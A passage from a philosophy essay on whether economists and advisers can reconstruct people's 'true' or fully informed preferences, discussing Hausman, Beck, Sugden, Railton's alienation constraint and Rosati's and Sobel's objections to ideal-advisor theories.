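Since 0.5^0.61 is about 0.655, *w*(0.5) is 0.655 / 1.310^1.639, or about 0.42. The patient gave a 50% chance of full health a weight of only 0.42, so the corrected value of her condition is 0.42.

A surgeon offers an operation with a 45% chance of full health and a 55% chance of death, so its expected utility is 0.45. The doctor should decline it on the uncorrected figure of 0.50 but go ahead on the corrected figure of 0.42. If the patient were awake, she would refuse, because she accepts such a gamble only when the odds are at least even. The fitted model also predicts her refusal, since *w*(0.45) is about 0.40, which is below 0.42. On the corrected figure, the doctor therefore recommends the operation in the name of the patient's own preferences,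 knowing that the patient would refuse it.

The recommendation is also sensitive to the value of *g*. With *g* = 0.7, the condition comes out at about 0.46, and the doctor should decline after all. If she has too few answers from this patient to estimate *g*, she may have to use an estimate from studies of other people, and whether she operates will then depend on how those people responded to gambles.

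The patient's caution was an error if she believed that the treatment would cure only 42 people in 100. Correcting her would then be like telling Ron which medicine works. But Infante and colleagues think it implausible that people who are told the probabilities reason from false beliefs about them. Anyone who has just heard that a chance is 1% can repeat the figure. The patient may understand that the treatment kills half the people who have it, and be unwilling to take that risk. In that case, her caution is part of what she values, and the doctor has replaced it with the attitude to risk that expected utility theory prescribes. Her answer to the survey question fits both explanations, so the doctor cannot use the formula to determine which is true. The doctor would have to ask the patient how she arrived at her answer.

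Defenders of the theory might say that the patient would correct herself if she saw the inconsistency. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its classic axioms, once had to correct himself in this way. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people share this pair of preferences, which violates Savage's axioms. The weighting function above fits the pair because it gives the step from a 99% chance to certainty about ten times the weight of the step from 10% to 11%.

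Savage rewrote the gambles as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets and noticed that in each pair 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so only the other eleven mattered. He asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would not, reversed his second preference, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had consulted his taste in a third situation and used it to decide which of his two original preferences to keep. Someone who trusted a different intuition could have reversed the first preference instead and been just as consistent. Savage was entitled to choose this way because the tastes were his own, but no economist could have deduced the result from his two original preferences.

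Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that whether true underlying preferences exist is controversial, and they prefer face-to-face interviews where possible. They defend their formula as the best they can think of when someone has to decide from poor data. Infante and colleagues do not object to this more modest claim, which they call regularisation. An economist whose model of unemployment gives each worker one home has to pick an address for people who have two, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Likewise, the doctor can fit the patient's answers to expected utility theory because she trusts that theory. But she should then say that she is recommending the operation by her own standard for decisions under risk, because saying that the patient would prefer it projects that standard onto the patient.

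### Hausman on cake and fruit

Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues in 2016 that economists can identify purified preferences without believing in inner agents. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, recounts Hausman's example. A woman generally cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but she sometimes goes on them anyway and regrets them immediately afterwards. She prefers cake to fruit when offered both, but Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would prefer the fruit if she were fully rational. His evidence is her concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret, which are all part of her actual psychology. He needs no theory about the mental processes that produced them.

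This is a good answer to the charge that every purifier must believe in an inner agent. It doesn't conflict with the cafeteria case, because Joe had nothing to settle his choice and this woman apparently does. But her regret is weaker evidence than it seems. She feels it when the pleasure is over and only the downside remains, so her regret may depend on timing as much as her appetite does.

Hausman later moved much closer to his critics. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022), he describes Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and is ashamed of it the next morning. She may feel that her preference for restraint expresses who she really is, but she could be wrong. She might instead be a repressed epicure who has never shaken off an ascetic upbringing. Hausman contrasts her with Gertrude in *Hamlet*,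 who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Like Ron, Gertrude needed only the facts, whereas Mary had no false belief about the mousse.

People often construct their preferences at the moment of choosing, and Hausman concludes that an economist who "purifies" a preference like Mary's invents an ordering that didn't exist. I think he is right about the hard cases, but his conclusion may go too far as a general rule. For example, someone who has kept to a diet for ten years and lapses once has given us plenty of evidence about what she wants.

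### Beck's closest consistent version

Beck thinks the two sides use different conceptions of rationality. On a procedural conception, a preference is rational if it results from the right process of reasoning. A purified preference must then come from a flawless reasoner, which is where the idea of the inner agent comes from. On a structural conception, rationality depends on whether a person's attitudes fit together, however she came by them. She might, for example, have revised them after a friend pointed out the mismatches.

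Beck accordingly defines a person's purified preferences as those of an alternative version of her who meets the requirements of structural rationality and whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to her own. The woman with the cake intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is up to her. One of these requirements, which Beck takes from the philosopher John Broome, is that anyone with these three attitudes also intends to choose the fruit. But she intends to choose the cake. If we replace that intention with an intention to choose the fruit and change nothing else, she meets the requirement. We may not also give her a passion for jogging, because consistency doesn't require it.

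Beck's account of purification does not depend on finding an inner agent, a second reasoner inside the person. He compares purification to cleaning up one's room, which does not require a tidy room to exist already inside the untidy one. But his account faces two challenges that a theory with an inner agent would have avoided.

The first objection is that the purified preferences are not actually hers. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, it is hard to see what the actual woman gains when we satisfy the preference of an imaginary one. Beck responds by adopting Hausman and McPherson's evidential account. A preference she would have if she were consistent might be good evidence of what benefits her. To link her hypothetical preferences to her actual welfare, he proposes a principle called Evidential Extension. Suppose two situations differ only in that the person is inconsistent in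 one and, with as few changes as possible, consistent in the other. If her consistent preferences are a good guide to her welfare in the situation where she has them, they are also a good guide to it in the situation where she does not.

One objection to the principle is that the inconsistent woman, given an apple, might trade it for a chocolate bar and even pay extra to do so. Beck answers that the apple would still be good for her. Her trade would show only that handing out apples is a poor way to help, and that we might do better to persuade her. This is plausible for an apple, which nourishes people whether or not they wanted it, but less so for a season ticket to the opera. If only the consistent version of someone likes opera, that version's preference for the ticket is weak evidence that the actual person would benefit from it.

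The other challenge is that several consistent versions may be equally close. If the woman dropped her intention to stay healthy, that would also be a single change, and she could then eat cake without contradiction. Beck suspects that dropping the intention would put her at odds with many of her other attitudes, but he grants that ties will be common. He breaks them by appealing to platitudes about welfare. Health is generally good for people, so the version who chooses fruit is the better guide. He uses platitudes only to break ties, so if a woman with perfectly consistent attitudes steadily preferred an unhealthy diet with a lot of cake, he would let her preference outweigh the platitude.

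This is a sensible way to decide what is probably good for her, but it isn't neutral. In a genuine tie, her own attitudes support fruit and cake equally, so the choice between them depends on the launderer's belief about what is good for people. Beck accepts that defenders of purification may have to make some minimal commitments about welfare that many of them wanted to avoid. The launderer can then claim that the fruit is probably better for her, but not that she would prefer it. The platitudes are also of limited use. Almost everyone agrees that health is good for people, but there is no platitude about how much security Lena should give up for music.

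A better way to break ties, where possible, would be to ask how much each attitude matters to the person. If the woman has cared about her health all her life and merely fancies some cake today, facts about her show that dropping the concern for health is surely the larger change. Beck leaves his measure of closeness open, but suggests that we might count the interventions needed to make someone consistent. He thinks differences of importance between attitudes will seldom cause trouble, because structural rationality usually leaves us to choose between attitudes of the same type, such as two intentions. But the intention to stay healthy and the intention to eat this cake are of the same type, and hardly anyone would give them equal weight.

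Even a well-measured answer may change. Beck notes that the woman's next choice of cake could strengthen her preference for it and so remove the inconsistency. The closest consistent version of her would then be the one who eats the cake.

### Do people have the preferences that economists attribute to them?

The philosopher Danny Scoccia accuses Thaler and Sunstein of crediting the people they nudge with preferences those people lack. Pension schemes show why the charge is hard to dismiss. Many employees stay in a scheme if their employer enrols them automatically, but stay out if they have to sign up. The employer might say that automatic enrolment helps them do what they really prefer. But the employees whose choice depends on the default give him the least evidence of a settled preference. Hausman thinks it more plausible that most of them form a preference on the spot, under the influence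 of the default. The employer may have good reasons for automatic enrolment, but he isn't entitled to claim that it helps these employees do what they already prefer.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If economists mean that purified preferences are actual mental states that people's choices fail to reflect, then every inconsistent choice is a case of weakness of will, which is a strange thing to say about someone who gives the common answers to Allais's problem. If they mean hypothetical preferences, these may have little to do with what the person cares about now. If someone knew everything ever published, she might no longer want to read and learn, but it would not follow that reading does nothing for her in her present ignorance.

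Thoma suggests preserving the link with the actual person by starting from that person's more basic attitudes, such as what she wants out of the options, and asking whether she went wrong in getting from these to her choice. On this basis Thoma defends a cautious method that the economists Bernheim and Rangel developed. The economist first discards any choices that are clearly mistakes. He then counts one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when the first is available. Where her choices change with the display or the wording, he leaves the question open. Suppose a single person valued the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. The economist can say that she is better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $9 than with the mug, but he leaves open whether the mug or $5 is better for her.

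Fumagalli uses the same method in his defence of informed-preference theories. He argues that economists can check whether preferences are well informed and consistent without assuming anything about the process that formed them, and so without assuming an inner agent. He also thinks economists have workable ways to reconstruct informed preferences. People's choices are rarely inconsistent throughout, so economists can often work from the consistent ones. They can also use evidence other than choices, such as eye tracking to see whether people looked at an option, or factual questions to test whether they understood it. Where a person's willingness to pay varies with the wording, economists can still set upper and lower bounds on it.

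These replies show that the critics are wrong if they conclude that nobody can ever reconstruct an informed preference. Checking people's understanding is especially useful, because it would identify the patient who thought that 50% meant 42%. But the doctor still wouldn't know whether to override a patient who understood the odds and was cautious anyway. Projection is most tempting in such cases.

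Fumagalli also argues that satisfying consistent preferences tends to leave people better off, partly because people with intransitive preferences are vulnerable to sure losses. Infante and colleagues had noted that somebody who refuses every exchange cannot lose money through a series of bad swaps, even though no consistent set of preferences explains her refusals. Avoiding exploitation is a good reason to fix some inconsistencies, but it does not require the consistent preferences that economists would like people to have.

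Fumagalli largely agrees with the critics about neutrality. He accepts that reconstructions typically rest on evaluative assumptions about welfare, and replies that this reflects the concept of welfare and is not a defect peculiar to informed-preference theories. This is a fair defence against rival theories, which make such assumptions too, but it does not help an economist who chose purification to avoid making them.

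### Doing without attributed preferences

Robert Sugden argues that economists should stop reconstructing preferences and look at what people are free to choose. Fumagalli (2022), who discusses the proposal critically in *Preferences versus opportunities*, takes its basic idea to be that a person is well off to the extent that she can choose whatever she might want and be willing to pay for. On this opportunity criterion, one policy gives her more opportunity than another if it offers everything the other does and something else she might conceivably want. Her choices need not be consistent. Joe gains when the cafeteria adds fruit to a menu that already has cake, even if he picks whichever is nearest.

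The criterion removes the need to say what Joe would prefer, but it leaves a great deal undecided because it compares two sets of options only when one contains the other. Fumagalli objects that this is too little to support informative measurements. If the cafeteria replaces the cake with fruit, neither menu contains the other, so the criterion does not rank them. Moving the fruit to the front leaves the menu unchanged, so the criterion gives the director no guidance on how to arrange her counter. Sugden would not be troubled by this, since he thinks that economists should address citizens rather than a benevolent planner, and that citizens who know their choices depend on context may still want officials to respect them. The unconscious patient is a harder case because she cannot use any opportunity the doctor gives her, and the doctor still has to decide.

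In another approach, generic means paternalism, the planner promotes goods that are useful for most aims, such as health, wealth and income, which the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods. She assumes only that most people will find money and good health useful for getting whatever they want later in life. This is much safer than assuming she knows how a particular employee ranks a comfortable retirement against holidays now. Hausman justifies nudges similarly. He relies on rules of thumb about prudent choices that hold for most people but not for everyone, and argues that displaying healthier food prominently will do little harm and is likely to benefit many.

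The approach also addresses harm that builds up over many choices, which correcting one choice at a time misses. No single bowl of salty snacks noticeably changes anyone's risk of a heart attack, so someone who enjoys each bowl and wants to avoid heart disease may never make a clearly mistaken choice, even though the whole series is harmful. A planner who looks at people's lives as a whole can take account of this harm without claiming that they secretly preferred to skip the snacks on any given evening.

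She still has to weigh such benefits against liberty and autonomy, which are also useful for most aims, and the approach does not specify exactly how. Her list of goods is not neutral. Lists of primary goods do not usually include pleasure, so the enjoyment people get from cake counts only indirectly, through their freedom to eat it. Some people may also have no use for a good that helps most others. An employee with a terminal illness, for example, gains nothing from a larger pension at seventy. Her employer should let her opt out easily, and he can do so without deciding whether she has understood her own preferences.

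## Alienation: when a supposed good means nothing to the person

Even when a launderer avoids projection, his conclusion may not matter to the person he is trying to help. Lena's scrupulous adviser kept his own values out of her informed preference, and she did not dispute his reasoning, but accountancy still meant nothing to her. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against his claim that accountancy is good for her, or only against acting on it.

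### Railton's requirement

Peter Railton made the best-known case that if a supposed good means nothing to a person, this counts against the claim that it is good for him. In "Facts and Values" (1986), he wrote that something is intrinsically valuable for a person only if it is connected to what he would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if he were thinking rationally and knew what was at stake. A view on which someone's good might fail to engage him in any such way would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of it. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, reports finding more citations of this passage than he can reasonably list, but little consensus about what it requires.

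Kelley (2024), in *The new internalism about prudential value*, uses the term "alienation constraint" for the requirement that nobody can be alienated from what is basically good for her. Something is basically good for her if it makes her life go better in itself, not just by leading to something else. The restriction to basic goods matters because people are often indifferent or averse to things that do them good. Root canal treatment, for example, need not appeal to the patient, because its value lies in ending the toothache. If the adviser means only that an accountant's salary would pay for Lena's music, her lack of interest in ledgers is no objection. The constraint applies if he means that a life in accountancy would itself be better for her.

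Fanciullo gives the example of Ann, whose job feels only tedious and meaningless to her. Her family is manipulative and toxic, and her religion only shames and demeans her. Work, family and religion may be good for most people, but it would be perverse to insist that Ann's are intrinsically good for her.

### What counts as alienation

Railton (1984) described alienation very roughly as a kind of estrangement that results in some loss, and added that the person may not notice the estrangement or the loss. When the adviser tells Lena what she would want if she were fully informed, her alienation could take a weaker or a stronger form.

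In the weakest form of alienation, Lena doesn't recognise the preference he attributes to her informed self as her own. This is poor evidence against him, because people fail to recognise many truths about themselves, and she might like the idea once she pictures it.

She might instead understand the preference fully but find nothing appealing in the work or the life that comes with it. This is the failure to engage that Railton had in mind.

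In the strongest form of alienation, Lena considers the life and rejects it. She may feel its attraction, but she thinks of friends who retrained and stopped playing, and decides she doesn't want to live like that. Rejection differs from even strong indifference because a person can reject a life that still attracts them, as a man does when he has given up gambling but is still tempted every day.

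A good can be surprising or unfamiliar without being alienating. If the adviser had told Lena that she would love accompanying silent films, which had never occurred to her, she might have been astonished and delighted. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of butter pecan ice cream, which he would like if he tried it. The flavour suits him even though he doesn't want it now, and a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Sobel adds that it would be strange to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because the desires one would form on their advice seemed threateningly alien.

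Lena might also disagree with the adviser only for the moment. She may think, for example, that he has underestimated what an established music teacher earns. If he shows her the figures and she then agrees with him, she was never alienated from his conclusion.

Surprise, unfamiliarity and factual disagreement tend to disappear as a person learns more or tries the thing for herself, so the adviser can infer very little from Lena's blank look in his office. If she completed an evening class in bookkeeping, did well and still felt nothing, he could no longer put her reaction down to novelty. Hawkins (2010), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, argues that someone may have a reason to choose a possible future now because it is better, although we should not expect her always to recognise this or be moved by it. Lena's present coolness is therefore compatible with accountancy becoming good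 for her later. It would be harder to say this if she were equally cold after ten years in the job.

### Internalism and negative attitudes

Many philosophers have tried to secure Railton's requirement through internalism about a person's good. According to the rough definition in Sarch (2011), in *Internalism about a person's good*, nothing can intrinsically enhance a person's well-being unless she is capable of caring about it. Kelley's definition is more exact. The particular states of affairs that are basically good for someone must be suitably connected, under the proper conditions, to her positive attitudes. A typical version has this form:

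*x* is basically good for *s* only if *s* would have a positive attitude towards *x* under conditions *C*.

The words "only if" make this a necessary condition, so internalists need not be preference theorists. A hedonist, for instance, could accept it by holding that everyone likes her own pleasures. People understandably thought internalism would rule out alienating theories. If alienation from something means having no positive attitude towards it, a theory that requires a positive attitude excludes alienation by definition.

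How much internalism excludes depends on *C*. A skilled hypnotist could probably get Lena to care about accountancy. If that makes her "capable of caring" about it, she is capable of caring about almost anything, and internalism excludes almost nothing. If *C* is instead her current state of mind, internalism excludes every pleasure she has yet to discover. A launderer who is free to choose *C* can therefore make the condition as easy to meet as he likes.

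Kelley identifies a different gap, which would remain even if everyone agreed on *C*. Existing formulations require a person to have a suitable positive attitude but ignore her negative ones. Suppose that Lena does retrain. (This example is not Kelley's.) She is a little proud of being an accountant, but she is also bored by it and ashamed of it, and most mornings she wakes feeling that she is wasting her life. Because her pride is a positive attitude, she meets the internalist's condition, even though she is deeply alienated from her work.

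Kelley's repair, which he calls the new internalism, is that something is basically good for a person only if she has a *net* positive attitude towards it. If Lena's pride has a strength of 2, and her boredom and shame have a combined strength of 9, her net attitude is −7 and the condition is not met. Nor is it met if she is indifferent, since her net attitude is then zero.

This handles the clear cases well, and a defender of the alienation constraint seems to need something like it. Close cases are harder. Suppose a cellist loves playing more than anything else and hates it nearly as much. If her hatred grew slightly, playing could no longer be basically good for her. Attitudes also don't come with numerical weights, so an official working out Lena's net attitude must decide how much daily boredom outweighs an occasional moment of intense pride, and he may use his own weights.

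### Valuing, acting and feeling

Fanciullo thinks philosophers have also been looking for the wrong kind of positive attitude. On the usual reading of Railton, which Fanciullo takes from the philosopher Dale Dorsey and calls the Resonance Constraint, a thing is good for someone only if she has the right sort of valuing attitude towards it. Fanciullo objects first that babies, cats and dogs do not seem able to value anything in this sense, but a baby's health is surely good for her. The second objection is that, under this constraint, a single eccentric could refute most theories of welfare. Someone might spend his whole life enjoying himself, eating, dancing, reading and playing, but not value enjoyment. If enjoyment cannot be good for him, then as far as enjoyment is concerned his life was no better than one spent staring without emotion at a wall.

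A defender of the constraint could reply that babies need a separate theory of welfare, as some philosophers hold. Fanciullo answers that we don't seem to mean something radically different when we say health is good for a baby and when we say it is good for us. That seems right, and it means that requiring someone to value a thing for it to be good for them is too demanding.

Being motivated, on the other hand, is too weak a requirement. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music and sees nothing good in having radios on. Similarly, when Ann goes to a pointless meeting, she must be motivated in some sense, or she would have stayed at her desk, but nothing about the meeting appeals to her.

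These cases are a problem for economists who infer preferences from choices. Ann chose the meeting over her desk, so an economist who watched her could record that she prefers it. If welfare consists in satisfying such preferences, the meeting is good for her. Alienation can therefore arise without any idealising, when an actual preference is only a disposition to choose.

Fanciullo requires what he calls affective engagement, rather than valuing or motivation. This is a positive feeling, such as enjoyment, liking or a desire with some warmth in it. His Engagement Constraint holds that a thing is intrinsically good for someone only if having it involves her being engaged in this way. She need not feel anything about the good itself. A man who has had years of joy and affection from his friends, but does not value friendship, meets the condition. He may disagree if told that his friendships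 are good for him, but telling him so is not intolerable. It would be intolerable to tell Ann that her family is good for her, because she feels nothing positive in connection with it.

This is a plausible explanation of why Ann's case is so stark, but the condition may be too easy to meet. Suppose Ann's colleagues are dull, her work is pointless, and once a week she enjoys solving a small problem with a spreadsheet. Her job now involves some positive feeling, so the Engagement Constraint no longer rules it out as a basic good. Kelley's point about negative attitudes applies here too. Under a constraint that combined the two proposals, we would compare Ann's moment of satisfaction with the rest of her week.

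The choice of constraint affects what Lena can say to her adviser. If he could show that she would enjoy accountancy day to day, he would satisfy Fanciullo's constraint even if she never came to value the work. She could still complain that it means nothing to her, but he could reply that the same is true of the man who does not value his friends.

### Could something be good for her anyway?

Sarch argues that we should not believe internalism. He considers Connie Rosati's case for it the most comprehensive, but contends that none of her five independent arguments succeeds. He agrees with Rosati that "two-tier" internalism is the best formulation, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

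A simple argument, which is an illustration and not a summary of any of Rosati's, gives some idea of how a case for internalism can go wrong:

1. If something is good for Lena, she has a reason to pursue it.
2. She can have a reason to do only what she could be moved to do.
3. So nothing is good for Lena unless she could be moved to pursue it.

Bernard Williams defended a claim like premise 2 about reasons for action. Someone could accept it and reject premise 1 by arguing that a thing may benefit a person who has no reason to seek it. Health, for example, benefits a baby before she can have reasons. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would require only that Lena could be moved to pursue her good. It would not require that her good appeal to her, since Quinn's man with the radios can be moved to do something that has no appeal for him.

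Internalism could be true even if the arguments for it fail, and its defenders can still appeal to intuitions about people like Ann. But Ann's family manipulates her and her religion demeans her, so the harm they do, rather than her indifference, may be why we deny that they are good for her. A better test would be a woman who is unmoved by her kind family and worthwhile job. Many people would still hesitate to call her life good, but they would probably be less certain that her family's kindness does nothing for her.

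An objective-list theorist can say that this woman has part of a good life but doesn't enjoy it. Her alienation would then be a misfortune, perhaps a serious one, but it would not refute the claim that her family is good for her. Alienation need not even be a misfortune. Railton observed in 1984 that what a person loses through alienation need not be valuable, and that the loss need not be bad overall. Someone who grows estranged from a cruel sect, for example, has lost something but is better off.

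Lena's adviser could give the same reply, that accountancy is good for her whether or not it ever engages her. He would then have to explain why it is good for her. He could not say that it is good because she would prefer it, since his reply makes its goodness independent of what she would prefer.

### Enoch's challenge

Preference theorists who take the constitutive view, on which a person's attitudes make things good for her, cannot treat alienation so lightly. They turned to preferences so that each person's good would depend on her. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked why they then consult attitudes she does not have. They can reply that actual attitudes lead to awkward results. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her miserable. Enoch accepts that idealised attitudes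 give better answers here, but he thinks a theory needs a further reason for using them.

Enoch compares preferences to a watch. We repair a watch because there is a correct time, whatever the watch shows, and we want the watch to track it. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, a slow watch could not be wrong and there would be no point in repairing it. Similarly, it makes sense to inform Lena's preferences if they are meant to track an independent fact about what is good for her. On the constitutive view there is no such fact, so Enoch sees no reason to improve them. His challenge does not affect the evidential view, because Hausman and McPherson treat preferences much as we treat a watch and can easily explain why they want accurate ones.

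The philosopher David Lewis had suggested an answer based on ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we then trust our desires more. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that a theorist who openly sets out to revise ordinary thinking about value could keep the practice and drop the belief. This concession is large because, as Sobel points out, many prominent defenders of idealisation have presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

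### Sobel's reply

Sobel agrees that idealisation is a way of getting facts right, but he thinks these are facts about what an option would be like and need not be facts about value. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils whichever flavour comes first. Each precaution gives her a more accurate impression of the flavours, and the testers can take it without knowing which one she will choose or having a view about which she should.

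The woman who longs for her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which differs from the one she would get. Sobel says that a desire formed with an accurate picture of its object is "more genuinely" for that object. If wanting a thing is what makes it good for someone, it makes sense to give most weight to desires for what the person would actually get. Theorists therefore have a reason to consult informed desires whether or not they like the results.

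He also doubts that idealisers rig their theories to produce the answers they want. He argues that anyone who wanted to do so would hardly choose a standpoint whose verdicts are so hard to know. This is a convincing defence of philosophers, who have to show that their theories fit the examples, but it is less reassuring about launderers. A careers adviser who wants his own opinion to prevail may find it useful that nobody can check what a fully informed Lena would say.

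Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's answer seems largely right about desires that rest on a mistake. People who discover such a mistake often say "that isn't what I wanted", and they can say it without believing in independent facts about value. The woman can withdraw her desire for the marriage on her own behalf, because the real marriage lacks everything that attracted her.

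Crediting someone with a desire she lacks is harder to justify than discounting a misinformed one. Lena has no mistaken desire for accountancy that better information could correct. In a talk at the University of Michigan, Dorsey argued that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different its roles in a theory can be. Discounting a misinformed desire and supplying a new one seem to be different roles. Sobel's reply covers supplying a new desire in cases like ice cream, because a person who has never tasted butter pecan already has the palate to enjoy it and already wants to eat something nice. She learns only which flavour would do.

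Donald Hubin holds that only a person's actual intrinsic desires count, meaning what she wants for its own sake, and that information helps her satisfy them. If she is disappointed by something she thought she wanted, he takes this as a sign that she never wanted it intrinsically. His view ties her good closely to who she is, but Enoch thinks that Hubin, too, must explain why some actual desires count and others do not. Sobel concludes from this that Enoch's starting point is too strict, because if we had to defer to every actual desire, we could never say that anyone had wanted what was bad for her.

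Accuracy also justifies less idealisation than many theorists want. It gives no reason to remove malicious desires, which may be well informed, or to make a person's desires consistent, since she can picture two lives accurately and want both. And it does not obviously require complete information. Sobel notes that Lewis asked only for accurate powers of imagination, and Williams only for the absence of false beliefs.

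Accurate information can also change a desire in ways that are hard to count as corrections. Suppose a man loves singing in a choir until someone plays him a faithful recording of his own voice, and he is so mortified that he never wants to sing again. By Sobel's standard, his old desire was not for singing as it really was. But he may have enjoyed making a noise with his friends and been under no illusion about that, and the recording may only have embarrassed him. To decide whether his new attitude has more authority than his old one, we have to know what he cared about in singing, which we can't learn from the accuracy of the recording.

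So Sobel's answer to Enoch is a good one when better information shows a person what she was really choosing, and she can see how her new desire grew out of what she already cared about. Lena may not be able to see that connection if learning the facts has changed her informed self's fundamental values. That self's desire for accountancy could rest on information that is accurate in every detail and still seem to Lena to have nothing to do with her. Rosati argued in 1995 that this problem threatens every theory that lets an ideal advisor, the fully informed version of a person, decide what is good for her.

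## Why a fully informed self may not speak for the person

To know what every life open to her would be like, Lena would need experiences, skills and sensitivities as well as facts, and acquiring them could change what she cares about. So idealising a person's preferences can itself alienate her from the result. The problem is worst for full-information theories, which identify a person's good with what she would want if she knew everything about her options.

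### Railton's ideal advisor

An idealised Ahmed had no use for a train timetable, though the actual Ahmed needed one. Railton's theory avoids this mismatch by treating the informed self as an advisor to the actual person and not as an example for her to copy. If *s* is the actual person and *s*⁺ is the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning, the two theories are:

- Exemplar: *x* is good for *s* if and only if *s*⁺ would want *x* for *s*⁺.
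- Advisor: *x* is good for *s* if and only if *s*⁺, contemplating the situation of *s*, would want *s* to want *x*.

*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) shows why the difference matters, though it discusses reasons for action rather than welfare. A squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tried to follow this example, she would hit her opponent once she was within reach. An advisor who knew this would want her to leave the court and calm down, which suits the actual player because it takes her temper into account.

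But it is unclear how the advisor should get from what she wants for herself to what she wants for someone else. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that John's desire for his neighbour to clean their shared path more often reveals John's goals, not what is good for the neighbour. If an informed self wanted leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, we would conclude that she had a perverse wish to see her actual self suffer. We naturally assume that the advisor is benevolent, but benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

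This circle is harmless on the evidential reading but a serious problem on the constitutive one. The arguments below apply even if we assume the advisor means well.

### Rosati on the advisor's authority

When we choose between very different lives, we often wish we could survey them all at once, knowing what each would be like from the inside. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this the ideal of a bird's-eye point of view. She argues that the person who occupied it might have no authority over the person who has to choose. In premises:

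1. If a theory identifies someone's good with what her fully informed self would want for her, the fact that this self wants something must matter to her, at least when she is calm and has the information ordinarily available.
2. To become fully informed, she would have to acquire capacities and experiences that may change what she cares about.
3. She may therefore deny that the informed person is really her, and be unmoved by what that person wants.
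4. So the theory can count something as good for her on grounds that do not matter to her.

The first premise doesn't require Lena to find accountancy attractive, as long as it matters to her that informed Lena would want it for her.

Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, illustrates the argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor, the fully informed version of herself, has to empathise with her friends to grasp fully how uncomfortable this makes them, and so may well want her to stop. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may see no reason to care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would.

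*The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) compares this objection to one against John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from the choices of imaginary contractors. Some critics doubt that such choices can bind actual people. Similarly, a person's hypothetical, fully informed self may have wishes that the actual person has no reason to adopt.

Rosati did not require the advisor to be the same person in the ordinary sense. Shemmer reports that she allowed the informed standpoint to have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that led us to seek it. If Lena consults her informed self because she is worried about paying the rent at fifty, and that self explains how accountancy would help, she has good reason to listen. She has much less reason if the recommendation comes from a love of orderly accounts that her informed self developed while becoming informed.

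One could reject the first premise, as Sarch would, but this is awkward for constitutive preference theorists, who want a person's good to depend on her own concerns.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, offers full-information theorists a better reply. Rosati objected that their theories identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives, so we should include them when we idealise. If the tactless woman is ashamed of her bluntness and wishes she were kinder, her empathetic advisor is close to the person she already hopes to become, so the advice has a claim on her that it would lack if she were proud of her bluntness. The reply therefore succeeds only for some people and some changes.

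Beaulieu also argues that the changes information brings about are beneficial. A defender of full information who uses this reply needs a standard of benefit. The argument is circular if that standard is what the informed self wants, and it relies on the person's ideals again if the standard is what the actual person aspires to.

Tubert would limit how much the advisor may change. Some desires depend on others, as when someone wants to take the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach and believes that the bus goes there. Tubert calls these motivated desires, and they should disappear if the belief behind them is false. An unmotivated desire, such as a longing for the beach that someone simply wakes up with, does not depend on another desire, and we cannot criticise it in the same way. Tubert's advisor must therefore treat the person's unmotivated desires as part of her circumstances.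 If Lena's love of playing is unmotivated, her advisor has to plan around it. This ensures that the advice connects with what Lena cares about, but it also prevents the advisor from concluding that she would be better off caring about something else.

Shemmer considers a weaker restriction. He imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and who then wants his actual self to convert too. This would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. Shemmer proposes that an advisor should give only advice that the person could in principle reasonably accept, even if she has to rely on someone she trusts to see the justification for it. This protects her from the advisor's own enthusiasms. But he argues that the most coherent version of Railton's theory, with this restriction, no longer matches our intuitions about well-being.

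### Sobel on living every life

Sobel defended idealisation against Enoch in 2009, but he had earlier rejected the idea that it could extend to full information. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel doubts that an advisor could assess every life open to a person. His argument runs as follows:

1. To rank the lives open to a person, her advisor must assess each of them accurately.
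2. She can assess some lives accurately only by experiencing them.
3. Experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.
4. So no single advisor can rank them all accurately.

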